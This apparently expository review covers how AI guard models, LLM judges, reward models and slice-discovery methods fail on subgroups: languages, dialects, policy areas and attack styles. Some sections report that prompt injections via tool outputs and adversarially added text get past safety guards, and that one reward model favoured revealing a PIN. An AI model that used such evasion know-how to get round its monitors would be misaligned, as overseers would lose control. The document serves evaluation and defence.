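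TS-Guard's block rate rose just as sharply on a Turkish request for a hotel recommendation in Paris, from 12% of the request's 26 steps to 92%. On one Swahili request, it fell from 92% to 33%. Long numbered lists of tasks were often the cause, but not always. Nemotron 3.5's block rate rose from 36% to 93% on a one-line Amharic request to show unread emails.

The gap is real, but "Turkish" is a poor description of the failing subgroup. Most Turkish requests caused Gemma no trouble, and the subgroup may be closer to "long lists of tasks in Turkish". This concentration of failures also weakens the statistics. Of 77 combinations of guard and language, 39 showed a significant shift in sensitivity or the false-positive rate, compared with about eight at most expected by chance. But the researchers calculated their margins of error by resampling the 589 runs, although the change in each run was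 to one of only 58 requests. They acknowledge that the margins are probably too narrow.

Translation quality is another uncertainty. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced all the translations, and nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic. They relied on two language models to check whether each translation still asked for the same task. One checker accepted 57 of 58 requests in Swahili but only 51 in Amharic. The team then repaired four of the Amharic translations, including one that had turned "both lunch and dinner" into "lunch or dinner". Remaining errors could account for some of the effect in Amharic, which is also the only language in the set with a non-Latin script.

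### What the controlled test leaves out

Only the request was translated, so in the roughly 60% of steps where the agent's record restates the request, the guard sees a Turkish request next to an agent reasoning about it in English. TS-Guard's language effect was 4.1 points on these steps and 2.4 on the rest, which suggests that it reacts to the mismatch. Nemotron 3.5's effect was 1.8 points on these steps and 2.8 on the rest, so it may be more likely to flag a request simply because it is in a foreign language. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had predicted larger effects where nothing restated the request, and they proposed this two-part explanation only after seeing the data.

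An agent working for a Turkish speaker might well reason in Turkish, and many of the emails and files it reads would be in Turkish too. That would remove the mismatch but could introduce other problems. The controlled test shows that the request's language can change a verdict, but to measure the error rate for Turkish-speaking users, a developer also needs complete records of the agent working in Turkish.

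Gemini's verdicts were perfectly stable because it could judge these steps from the rest of the record, without the user's request. When the researchers deleted the request, Gemini gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. Its stability is therefore not a measure of how well it understands requests in Amharic. Its ability to use the request would matter if the same action could be safe or unsafe depending on what the user had asked for.

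Testing that ability requires changing a property that ought to change the verdict. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, did this with 123 actions from AgentDojo, the benchmark that also supplied the runs in LinguaGuardBench. Each action appears in two versions that differ only in where the instruction came from. In one it came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, such as a web page, which has no authority to give orders. A good guard should give the second version a higher risk score.

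A model with half a billion parameters gave both versions the same score in all 123 pairs. A model with 3 billion scored the unauthorised version higher in 15 pairs and tied on the other 108. One with 7 billion got 116 right, tied on six and got one wrong. Counting each tie as half right, the three models scored 50%, 56% and 97%. The smallest model would get a perfect score on a test that rewarded only stable verdicts, so a guard needs to pass both that kind of test and this kind, where the two versions should score differently.

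### Results by task

A guard developed for one task can fail on another even when the language stays the same. Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to recognise harmful content, flagged 85% of the violations in Ray's set of 60 tool calls, but only 54% of 35 injected instructions from AgentDojo. Its false-positive rates on the two sets were 9% and 10%, so a general drop in flagging can't explain the difference. Ray attributes it to the categories of harmful content, which only partly cover the ways an agent can break a policy. For instance, an instruction to forward a file contains nothing offensive and is dangerous only if the wrong person gave it.

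The comparison was not controlled, because one set contained complete tool calls and the other contained only short instructions without the surrounding record. The second figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 38% to 70%, because it is based on only 35 injections.

Ray then let agents run with a guard in place. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in each of AgentDojo's four environments, with no guard and with a guard that used a 7-billion-parameter model.

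| Environment | Runs | Successful attacks, no guard | Successful attacks, with guard | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 105 | 25 | 11 | 35% |
| Banking | 144 | 12 | 10 | 32% |
| Travel | 140 | 8 | 9 | 0% |
| Office work | 560 | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| All | 949 | 45 | 30 | 12% |

In the bottom row, the guard appears to stop a third of the attacks, but nearly all of the improvement is in Slack. In travel the guard did nothing, because it never gave an action a risk score above the threshold. After allowing for the differences between environments, Ray found no significant overall effect. The drop in Slack was significant on its own, but Slack was one of several environments where a drop could have appeared.

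A stricter guard, with a smaller model and a lower threshold, cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 by blocking 78% of all actions. In office work, where no attack had succeeded even without a guard, it blocked 85% of actions, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

### Results by attack style and policy

Attackers can choose their methods, so a guard's performance against a mixture of attacks is a poor guide to its performance against the next attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that against the same guard, one family of attacks succeeded 3% of the time and another 19%. A developer who had tested only the first family would have underestimated the second family's success rate by a factor of about six.

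A guard's performance also depends on which rule a message breaks. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 safety rules from over 150 published policies in areas such as social media, finance and law. They used language models to write messages that break each rule and harmless messages on the same topics, then tested 19 guards on them, all from mid-2025 or earlier.

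They scored the guards mainly with F1, which combines precision P and sensitivity R in one number: F1 = 2PR / (P + R). On Instagram's policies, the average F1 across the guards was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. The hate speech score is only slightly higher than a guard would get by flagging everything. Roughly half of the messages break a rule, so that guard would have a precision of about 0.5, a sensitivity of 1 and an F1 of about 0.667. The score of 0.273 means that the guards missed most of the violations, because a guard that catches at least half of them on such a test has an F1 of at least about 0.4.

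Updating a guard can improve it on some rules and make it worse on others. Across Instagram's 23 risk categories, the average F1 of Meta's Llama Guard rose from 0.294 in its first version to 0.605 in its fourth. Sensitivity in other areas followed a different course. (The third version comes in two sizes, and these are the figures for the larger one.)

| Policy area | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
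|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging and posting platforms | 23% | 36% | 49% | 55% |
| Finance | 14% | 83% | 49% | 61% |
| Cybersecurity | 47% | 86% | 70% | 76% |
| EU AI Act | 11% | 53% | 39% | 4% |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 10% | 60% | 25% | 3% |

A company that upgraded from the second version to the fourth because of the fourth's social media results would have lost nearly all its ability to detect the GDPR violations. However, the second version may have been so sensitive partly because it flagged too much. In finance it caught 83% of violations, but its F1 was 0.646, slightly below the score for flagging every message. Progress was uneven even on common risks, with F1 for hate speech on Instagram falling from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth.

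Attack style and policy area also interact. Kang and colleagues took rule-breaking messages that five of the guards had all caught and added text designed to get them past a guard. LLM Guard, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, then missed 64.5% of them on average, with a range from 33.2% in finance to 99.1% for the GDPR. WildGuard, the most robust of the five, missed 3.6% in finance and 35.6% for the GDPR. A tester who checked plain messages in every policy area but attacks only in finance could have missed the worst combination.

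Test format can also affect the results. On programming and cybersecurity rules, nearly all the guards that worked reasonably well did better on whole conversations than on single messages, probably because a conversation reveals more about what the user wants. A guard's score on conversations may therefore overstate how well it handles single messages.

### Judges in languages other than English

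A tester can label an agent's action as unsafe once and reuse the label in every language. The quality of a Bengali answer is harder to label because someone who reads Bengali has to rate it. Those ratings are scarce, so developers may be tempted to check instead whether several language-model judges agree.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested whether that works. They took 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each scored by three people, and had five language models score them too. The first three columns of figures are average correlations between two individual scorers.

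| What they scored | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Invented information | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the first two qualities, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. They shared some standard that the human raters did not. Adding more judges helped only up to a point, because averaging cancels each judge's own errors but not the ones they share. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that, for these two qualities, even an unlimited number of similar judges would track the human scores less closely than one more person would. On the checkable requirements, two judges were enough to do better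 than one person.

These comparisons are fair only if judges and people are compared with the same kind of reference. An average of three people's scores contains less random error than one person's score, so it is easier to correlate with. For the checkable requirements, using that average as the reference raises the judges' correlation from 0.418 to 0.519. The judges then appear to beat human raters, but only because the human figure of 0.474 is the correlation between two individual people.

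The judges agreed more with each other than with people in all eight languages, and the gap ranged from 0.005 in Telugu to 0.227 in Bengali. A small gap is only mildly reassuring, because it would also appear if the judges agreed neither with people nor with each other. The ranking of languages is uncertain because each had 60 to 300 answers, and a correlation based on 60 answers has a margin of error of about 0.25. Some of the judges, including GPT-4, are old, and newer ones may match human ratings more closely.

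Researchers often skip this check where they most need it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used judges in multilingual work or in languages with little data. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with people or other reference labels in at least one language, but that language was sometimes English. One team built a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, then compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers reported no check of the judge, and three of those used it on languages with little data, such as Nepali and Yoruba. Saying that a judge has been validated is therefore of little use without saying in which language. Even then, a judge that agrees well with people across a whole test may be poor at choosing between responses to the same prompt.

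### High agreement can hide a failure to find defects

Sometimes the subgroup that matters is the small set of cases where the expected answer is wrong. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. One sentence is meant to be acceptable and the other not, and researchers use the pairs to test whether language models can tell which is which. Some pairs are faulty because native speakers disagree with the intended judgment. Tang and Qu asked whether language models could replace human checkers in finding these pairs.

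The test used 348 English sentence pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, each judged by 12. A pair counts as rejected if at most half of the people chose the intended sentence, which happened for 19 English pairs and 112 French ones. Three recent models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna) checked every pair in two ways, by choosing the better sentence and by rating each sentence separately. In the table, "agreement" is the share of pairs on which a checker's preference matched the majority's among the remaining people, and "found" is the share of rejected pairs that it flagged.

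| Checker | Agreement, English | Found, English | Agreement, French | Found, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% | 86% | 50% |
| Majority of five people | 93% | 44% | 93% | 49% |
| Models choosing a sentence | 94–95% | 9–20% | 90–92% | 38–46% |
| Models rating each sentence | 81–90% | 38–52% | 74–79% | 68–75% |

In English, the models that chose a sentence agreed with the majority more often than five people did, but they found at most a fifth of the rejected pairs. Agreement has the same weakness here as accuracy does when harm is rare. People supported the intended sentence in 329 of the 348 pairs, so a checker that always approved the author's choice would agree with them about 94.5% of the time without finding any of the rejected pairs.

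One person isn't a very good checker either. The others rejected only about 16% of the English pairs that a single person flagged. The models raised fewer false alarms when they chose between the sentences, but in English they still did somewhat worse than one person on F1, which accounts for both false alarms and missed pairs. The English figures depend on only 19 pairs, and a rejected pair may reflect differences in dialect more than a mistake by its author. In French, the models that chose between the sentences did slightly better on F1 than one person but worse than a majority of three. Models that rated the sentences separately found more of the rejected pairs in both languages, but they also flagged between 5% and 23% of the pairs that at least three quarters of the people supported.

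Many of the false alarms were also pairs that language models tend to get wrong. Tang and Qu gave the pairs to ten smaller open models and looked only at pairs that most people supported. The models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the pairs that Gemini's ratings had flagged than on those it had accepted. Using Gemini to clean the French test would remove 426 pairs, but people had rejected only 85 of them. The other 341 were good pairs. Across the two languages, removing the flagged pairs raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed. A replication in Dutch, with the whole method fixed in advance, found a gap of 13.4 points between accepted and flagged pairs.

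The checker here shares weaknesses with the models under test, so it removes some of the test examples that would reveal those weaknesses. A developer who uses one language model to clean the test set for another could remove a failing subgroup before anyone measures it.

### Reward models and African American Language

Reward models learn from people's choices between responses, and some users may write differently from those people. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They started with 1,843 prompts in mainstream American English, each with a better and a worse response. They converted the prompts and both responses to AAL using grammar and spelling rules that other researchers had checked with AAL speakers or AAL-speaking linguistics students.

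All 17 models ranked the better response first less often in AAL. The drop averaged 4 percentage points, ranged from 1 to 7, and was significant for 12 models. One of the best models fell from 89% to about 85%. Some individual changes were more worrying than the average suggests. One reward model preferred the response that refused when a user asked for their partner's phone PIN in mainstream English, but preferred the response that gave the PIN when the same request was in AAL.

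Both responses were in the same dialect, so a fixed penalty for AAL would not have affected these results. Such a penalty would matter when responses in different dialects compete, because training a language model on the scores would push it towards mainstream English. Mire and colleagues therefore also compared the scores of the same text in the two dialects. Every model scored the mainstream version higher, with average differences of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, which is moderate to large.

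But the reward models might have scored the converted texts lower because the conversion made them clumsy. In an earlier evaluation, AAL-speaking students gave texts converted with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping their meaning but 3.01 for sounding natural. The team's second dataset gives this explanation some support. It has 2,365 texts that people wrote in AAL or transcribed from AAL speech, each with a human translation into mainstream English. Eleven of the 17 models gave the AAL versions a higher average score, nine of them significantly, and the other six scored the mainstream versions higher. The average differences ranged from 0.65 standard deviations in favour of AAL to 0.34 in favour of mainstream English.

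The AAL texts were translations in the first dataset and originals in the second, so a general preference for originals could explain part of the pattern in both. The second dataset is also limited because most of its texts are tweets, which the researchers had to score without a prompt, while reward models normally score responses to prompts. It therefore remains unclear whether reward models penalize or favor authentic AAL, and the direction seems to differ between models.

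The drop in accuracy is more consistent, but clumsy text could also make it harder to tell a good response from a bad one. One could check this by altering mainstream English just as mechanically, without moving it towards AAL, and measuring how far accuracy falls. This would serve the same purpose for dialect as the placebo and the English rewordings did for translation. All 17 models date from before February 2025, so a developer using a newer one would have to run the test again, preferably with prompts that AAL speakers wrote and those speakers' own choices between the responses.

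## Searching for subgroups nobody has labelled

Mire and colleagues could test reward models on African American Language because they already suspected that dialect mattered. When nobody suspects that a property matters, researchers can use slice discovery, which needs no subgroup labels. It automatically searches for groups of similar examples, called slices, on which a model makes unusually many errors.

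Most methods follow the same steps. The algorithm turns each example into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar examples get similar numbers. It groups examples with similar embeddings and, in many methods, similar errors. It then ranks the groups so that the tester sees the most suspicious ones first. A person or another model looks at typical members of a group and describes what they have in common. Finally, a person checks whether the model being tested really does worse on examples that fit the description. The choice of embedding limits which groups can be found, because no algorithm can separate two kinds of example that have the same embedding.

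### Clustering a model's own features

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a basic version in 2019, alongside their manual labelling and auditing. They used k-means, an algorithm that places k centre points, assigns each example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Their embeddings were the numbers the classifier computes just before its final output.

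They clustered the positive cases in each test set, with k from two to five. For each k, they considered only clusters of more than 100 cases and picked the two whose error rates differed most. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were farthest apart. The table shows how common three known features were in the final pair.

| Feature | High-error cluster | Low-error cluster |
|---|---|---|
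| Chest drain, in collapsed lungs | 17% | 84% |
| Metal hardware, in abnormal limb X-rays | 29% | 26% |
| Degenerative joint disease, in abnormal limb X-rays | 12% | 8% |

For collapsed lungs, the clusters came close to the division a radiologist had found by reading the model's errors, between X-rays with and without chest drains. A person comparing the clusters would probably notice the drains. The method failed on the limb X-rays, where the two clusters contained almost the same share of each feature, even though the model was far better at detecting metal than degenerative disease.

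### How Domino works

K-means ignores errors when it forms the groups, and the classifier's own features may not record the property that matters. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a method of the same name that addresses both weaknesses.

Domino takes its embeddings from a separate model trained on images paired with text, such as OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs. Training moves the embeddings of an image and its caption closer together, so the embeddings tend to capture what people mention when they describe pictures. CLIP captures little medical knowledge, so the team trained similar models on chest X-rays with radiologists' reports, and on recordings of brain activity with neurologists' reports.

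To form the groups, Domino fits a mixture model, which assumes that every example came from one of several hidden groups. Each group S_j has its own typical embeddings (a bell curve in many dimensions), its own mix of true labels and its own mix of model predictions. Write z_i for the embedding of example i, y_i for its true label and ŷ_i for the model's prediction. The algorithm looks for the groups that maximise

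ℓ = Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) × P(z_i | S_j) × P(y_i | S_j)^γ × P(ŷ_i | S_j)^γ.

P(S_j) is the group's share of the data. The next factor is high when the example looks like the group's other members, and the last two are high when its true label and the model's prediction are typical of the group. The weight γ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with appearance.

Suppose two equally large groups contain only diseased patients, and the classifier misses the disease in 80% of group A and 20% of group B. It also misses the disease in an X-ray whose embedding fits B a thousand times better than A. With γ = 1, the miss favours A by only 4 to 1, so the X-ray goes to B. With γ = 10, the miss favours A by 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, so the X-ray goes to A. A high γ therefore produces groups with consistent errors, while a low γ produces groups whose members look alike. Eyuboglu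 and colleagues used 10 and advise users to lower it if the groups seem incoherent.

The fitting procedure alternates between estimating which group each example belongs to and updating the groups. It starts from groups that each contain mostly one kind of outcome, such as misses or false alarms. Domino fits 25 groups and ranks them by how far the mix of predictions differs from the mix of true labels. A group with equal numbers of misses and false alarms would score zero despite its errors, but the choice of starting groups makes such mixtures less likely.

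Domino describes a group by averaging the embeddings of the group's members and subtracting the average for the most common class in the group. For a group of undrained collapsed lungs, this removes most of what the images share with other images of collapsed lungs. Domino then searches a list of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches what remains. For chest X-rays, the list came from about 160,000 pieces of text in doctors' reports.

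### The test on 1,235 planted slices

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's failures, so Eyuboglu and colleagues created failures to look for. They altered existing datasets, trained a model on each, and kept the 1,235 cases where the model's accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points on a known slice. In 202 cases the slice was rare in training, in 327 it had unreliable labels, and in 706 the model could use a shortcut that failed on the slice.

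Domino recovered the planted slice in 36% of cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The figure may slightly understate Domino's performance, because a trained model can also have real failures that nobody planted, and the test doesn't count those. But the team defined the slices by existing labels, such as hair colour or type of object, and failures that nobody has a word for may be harder to find with embeddings learned from captions.

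On shortcut slices, Domino sometimes did worse than a much simpler method, which sorts the examples into correct detections, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. If a model relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, its misses will mostly be collapsed lungs without drains, and its false alarms will mostly be healthy lungs with drains. A tester who suspects a shortcut should therefore look at the misses and the false alarms separately before trying a more complex method.

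The choice of embedding also mattered. On everyday photographs, with trained models, CLIP and a strong model that had learned from images alone both beat the classifier's own features by nearly 15 percentage points, measured by the share of a group's ten most typical members that belonged to the planted slice. CLIP did no better than the image-only model. The classifier's own features trailed by much less on shortcut slices, probably because a model that uses a shortcut has to represent it internally. That would explain why k-means on the classifier's own features could find the chest drains.

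On everyday images, Domino's first choice of description was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. The right word was among its first ten choices in 49% to 57% of cases.

### Searching combinations of recorded attributes

If the data include many recorded attributes, a tester can search for subgroups without using embeddings. Eyuboglu and colleagues cite SliceFinder and SliceLine as tools that search for conditions under which a model does badly, such as "language is Turkish and the message has fewer than 100 characters". Each condition defines a subgroup exactly, so anyone can collect new examples of it and test the model again.

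As with schema completion, the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes, and the search can't find a failure connected with something nobody recorded, such as the chest drains. More slices will also look bad by chance in a larger search.

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on models that detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and skin cancer in photographs. They used a version of Domino that forms groups from embeddings and predictions but not true labels, so that hospitals could also apply it to new, unlabelled images. It sorted each test set into 15 groups.

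The researchers first tested the method on X-rays with two artificial marks added, a hospital tag and a pattern of bright lines, each more common in patients with the disease. Without labels for either mark, the method found groups whose accuracy matched the true subgroups' accuracy. It also found a group that matched neither mark and may reflect some other property of the original images.

On the unaltered X-rays, the model's accuracy was below 60% in some of the discovered groups and around 90% in most of the others. Grouping the images by any of the 20 recorded attributes, which included age, sex and other diseases, produced no group this weak. Some of this contrast may come from the team's method of comparison. They summarised the metadata results by giving each image the average accuracy of all the metadata groups it belonged to, and averaging pulls extreme values towards the middle.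 Dividing the images into 15 groups can also produce more extreme accuracies than dividing them into men and women.

### What 5% accuracy means in the skin-lesion group

In the skin photographs, the model was right about only 5% of one group, which contained 721 harmless lesions and 17 cancers.

An accuracy of 5% on 738 lesions means about 37 correct classifications. The model must have wrongly flagged between about 684 of the 721 harmless lesions, if it missed all 17 cancers, and about 701, if it caught them all. Its false-positive rate in this group was therefore between 95% and 97%, but its sensitivity could be anything from 0% to 100%. The model may have caught every cancer in the group, even though a reader could take "5% accuracy" to mean that it missed them.

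The grouping method makes such a result likely. Bissoto and colleagues set γ to 50 for the skin data, so the model's predictions strongly influenced how the lesions were grouped. When cancer is rare, most lesions a model flags will be harmless. An algorithm that puts flagged lesions in one group will therefore find low accuracy there, whatever the lesions look like.

The group may still be worth investigating. The groups found in the skin data matched visible features such as a lesion's colour and area, so the false alarms may be concentrated among lesions that look a certain way. To check, a tester would describe that appearance, collect all the lesions that fit it, including those the model did not flag, and compute the false-positive rate again. If the rate stays near 95%, the model has a serious problem with these lesions. If it falls to the rate for other harmless lesions, the group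 was only a collection of false alarms.

### Whether people draw correct conclusions from slices

A slice is useful only if someone can tell from it where the model fails. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students who had some experience of machine learning. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photographs containing a known object, such as an airplane or broccoli, and the photographs in which a model had failed to detect the object were marked. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. For each set, the students described a kind of image on which they thought the model did badly.

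The researchers then collected up to 40 images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model detected the object at least 20 percentage points less often in those images than in typical images of the object.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
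| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino was significantly better than randomly chosen errors. More than a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino's slices were still wrong, as were about half of those based on PlaneSpot's.

Descriptions that fitted their slice well were no more likely to be correct. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of airplanes in any weather, and 100 photographs show airplanes in fog. The model will miss about 30 of them. If an algorithm puts 20 of those misses in one slice, the slice will be coherent and easy to describe as "airplanes in fog", even though the model is no worse in fog than in sunshine.

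The three students who described each slice also often disagreed. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all different for 30%. A team that asks several people to describe a slice independently will therefore often get several hypotheses to test.

The study was small, and students looking at everyday photographs may do better or worse than radiologists looking at X-rays. The researchers dropped 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching images for each, so the results are least informative about rare subgroups. But earlier evaluations had mostly tested whether people could describe the slices, without checking whether the descriptions were true.

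### Text

Reviewers can often recognise a pattern from a few errors, but labelling every example of it takes much longer. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, studied how to reduce the labelling needed. A reviewer labels a few examples as inside or outside the subgroup, or "slice", and a small classifier is trained on those labels. The algorithm then repeatedly selects the examples the classifier is least certain about, gets the reviewer's labels for them and retrains the classifier.

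They tried this on online comments from Jigsaw, using embeddings from Meta's Llama 3.1. On a slice called "disagree", which is based on readers' reactions to comments, the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels, 2% of the 12,504 available. A simpler classifier needed 1,000 labels to reach 83.0%. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a long list. Labelling uncertain examples worked better than labelling random ones.

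Slices of comments about women or Christians needed only a few hundred labels, probably because such comments share obvious words. On some reaction-based slices, accuracy barely improved over the first 1,000 labels. As with rare harm, accuracy can look high on a small slice even when the classifier finds few of its members.

The experiment tested whether the classifier could learn slices that other people had already defined, so despite the name, it didn't discover anything unknown. The method is better suited to following up an error audit. For the messages that switch language halfway through, for instance, a reviewer could label a few hundred examples and use a classifier to estimate the rest.

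*BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) describes a more open-ended search for contexts in which one language model predicts text better than another. The method represents each word by 768 numbers from an embedding of the word in its context, plus the probabilities that the two models gave to that word. Two numbers among 770 would have little influence, so the researchers scale up the probabilities until they account for 70% of the list's total magnitude.

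A sparse autoencoder then learns 3,000 features from these lists. For each feature, the researchers take up to 50 of the words that activate it most strongly. They keep the feature if the two models' probabilities typically differ by more than 0.1, or if one is typically more than about 2.7 times the other. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes a description of the feature and checks it in a second pass. The researchers correct inaccurate descriptions and discard features with no clear pattern.

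They applied the method to about 80 million words from web pages, books, code and other sources. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 had almost the same perplexity (9.86 and 9.80), which measures how poorly a model predicts text. They still found specific contexts in which one model did better than the other. In other comparisons, larger models were better at archaic spelling and vernacular, and models trained for chat were better at some kinds of dialogue. The features can be very narrow, such as the word "were" in phrases like "if you were".

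The researchers evaluated the method mostly by reading its results, and they took each feature's example words from the same text they had used to train the autoencoder, so a developer would need fresh text to confirm a difference. Predicting a word well is also different from judging a message correctly. But the same design could compare two versions of a guard, using their harm scores in place of the two probabilities. This would show which kinds of message the update scored differently, though the developer would need reference labels to tell improvements from new mistakes.

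### Slices built from concepts

Someone has to interpret the groups that embeddings produce, and automatic descriptions can be badly wrong. In one comparison, Domino's method described a group of misclassified women as "man". *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this interpretation step by using a concept bottleneck model. This model first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as a bird's size or wing colour, and then chooses a class from those predictions alone.

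CB-SLICE changes one concept at a time to see which concepts most affect the model's answers on misclassified examples. It groups those examples by their predicted values for these concepts, then describes each group by the concepts that most determine membership. It ranks groups higher when their members have similar concepts and receive the same wrong answer, and it penalises very small groups.

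The researchers tested it on four image datasets with known failures, such as waterbirds photographed on land. The table shows the share of each group's ten most typical members that belonged to the known failing subgroup the group matched best. GEORGE is the clustering method from Sohoni and colleagues' work on rare subgroups, Spotlight looks for a region of the embedding with high error, and HiBug2 searches combinations of automatically generated attributes. The researchers applied all the methods to concept bottleneck models trained in the same way.

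| Method | Birds | Faces | Cats and dogs | Sums of two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 11% | 17% | 21% | 5% |
| Spotlight | 5% | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| GEORGE | 22% | 49% | 83% | 17% |
| HiBug2 | 20% | 55% | 60% | 50% |
| Domino | 72% | 63% | 70% | 44% |
| CB-SLICE | 78% | 92% | 82% | 95% |

A group's ten most typical members can make it seem a closer match to the failing subgroup than it is. On the birds, 72% of Domino's top ten belonged to the failing subgroup, but only 17% of all the members did, so an error rate for the whole group would mostly measure other birds. For CB-SLICE, 70% of all the members belonged to the failing subgroup.

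CB-SLICE had two advantages in this comparison. It groups only errors, which are already concentrated in the failing subgroups, while the other methods also have to handle correct answers. More importantly, its list of concepts included the properties that defined most of the failures. The bird data, for example, came with labels for the background. A failure caused by something missing from the list would be much harder for it to describe. Someone also has to supply concept labels for the training data, which can be as much work as listing subgroups in advance.

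Its explanations can still be more informative than a subgroup's name. The model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the background alone did not explain its mistakes. In one group of misclassified land birds, the model had wrongly predicted "medium size", a concept associated with waterbirds in about 94% of cases. On the digits, the method found a failure that nobody had planted, in which the model misclassified some right-hand threes as twos.

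### Predicting missing metadata

Testers often know which attributes matter but have few labels for them. *Beyond Metadata* proposes CAPRA, which predicts attributes such as image quality or the patient's age band from the image itself. The predictions are probabilities, which CAPRA corrects using a small set of images with true labels. It gives most weight to attributes that it can predict reliably and are associated with large differences in performance.

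On photographs of the retina, most of the benefit came from labelling between 2% and 5% of the data. The largest performance gap on these photographs was 18 percentage points, between age groups. On skin lesions, the largest gap was 50 points, between lesions on different parts of the body.

Predicted attributes are better for locating a problem than for measuring it. On the retinal images, CAPRA's groups agreed with the most important true attribute 83% of the time, but their performance gap was 19.0 points, compared with 4.9 for groups based on true metadata. On skin lesions, the gap was 10.8 points for the predicted groups and 33.4 for the true ones. A tester who finds a gap this way should collect true labels for a sample before reporting the size of the gap. CAPRA also can't find a subgroup that no one has thought of, because a developer has to choose the attributes.

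### Whether learned features hide faults in the images

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, raise a more basic objection to searching with embeddings. Training teaches a network to ignore variation irrelevant to its task, such as slight blur or a scanner's noise. If such variation still causes errors, the network's features may contain little trace of it, and clustering those features won't reveal the problem.

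The researchers, who work at the medical AI company AZmed, therefore describe each X-ray by its frequencies. A Fourier transform F splits an image into patterns of different fineness. Low frequencies correspond to broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies to fine detail and noise. For each frequency r, they average the strength of the patterns over all directions:

P(r) = average of |F(u, v)| over all points (u, v) at distance r from the centre.

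They measure the distance between two images as one minus the correlation between these profiles. An overall change in signal strength leaves the distance unchanged, but a change in the balance between coarse and fine detail increases it. They then cluster images with similar profiles.

Models trained to detect three chest conditions varied more in performance between these clusters than between random groups of the same sizes and class balance, in some cases nearly twice as much. In images from a hospital system outside the training data, the AUC for detecting fluid around the lungs was 0.645 in the worst cluster, compared with 0.824 to 0.863 in groups based on age, sex and the direction of the X-ray.

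That worst slice is less informative than it appears. Its AUC matches the paper's figure for a group of outliers, which the researchers formed by merging all clusters with fewer than 10 images. These images may be unusual in different ways. The outliers had a lower AUC than the full test set in seven of nine combinations of dataset and condition, and a higher one in the other two. On images from the hospital that supplied the training data, the outliers did not stand out. The researchers also found no visible or demographic difference that readily explained the results, so a hospital would struggle to turn such a slice into a rule about which X-rays to distrust.

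The experiments also do not test the central objection, because Halimi and colleagues compared their method with two techniques for detecting unusual images but not with clustering on learned features.

Other studies have used learned features to find image faults. Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, examined two models that use ultrasound videos to estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. They clustered 4,010 videos using features from four networks, including the two models themselves. Such clusters can change with the random starting point, so they repeated the clustering many times and kept the stable groups. Features from all four networks revealed groups with high errors. Both models did poorly on videos recorded with a contrast agent and on videos with a poor view of the heart.

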